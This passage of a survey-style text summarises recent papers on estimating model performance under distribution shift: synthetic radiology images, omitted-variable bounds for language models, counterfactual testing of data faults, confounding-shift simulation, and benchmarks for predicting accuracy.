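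The generated images still depend on which attributes the researchers include. *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (2025) describes two tasks in which models did well on the original population and much worse on a new one. Synthetic images with the new population's attributes showed the decline in both tasks. But the errors were distributed differently on synthetic and real images, because patients with the same recorded attributes can have different body compositions. The paper concludes that the method works only if the attributes capture whatever causes the bias.

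*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses the same gap for language models by calculating a worst case. A model's internal representation of a text may not contain everything that differs between two populations, so adjusting for the representation alone leaves performance on the new population uncertain. The paper limits how much the omitted variables can matter with three sensitivity parameters, then finds the worst performance within those limits. Estimating the parameters from data requires some labelled examples from the new population. With these, one can raise the parameters until the worst case matches the observed performance.

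Even an accurately measured shift can have more than one cause. Average income in a customer database may fall because the customers have changed or because a faulty program records some incomes as zero. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces observed changes of both kinds on older data with known labels to estimate a model's current performance and how much of the lost performance a repair would recover. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

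The links between variables can change as well. Suppose one clinic in the training data supplied mostly sick patients and another mostly healthy ones. A model may learn to recognise the clinic instead of the illness, and fail when the mix of patients at each clinic changes. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) provide software that simulates such changes in graded steps. They find that models trained in the ordinary way are vulnerable to these changes.

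With unlabelled data from the new population, one can try to predict accuracy without modelling the shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current prediction algorithms fail when a strong but misleading correlation, like the one between clinic and illness, defines the subpopulations. Five algorithms did much better on single categories of the PACS image collection, where there was no such correlation. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across these categories.
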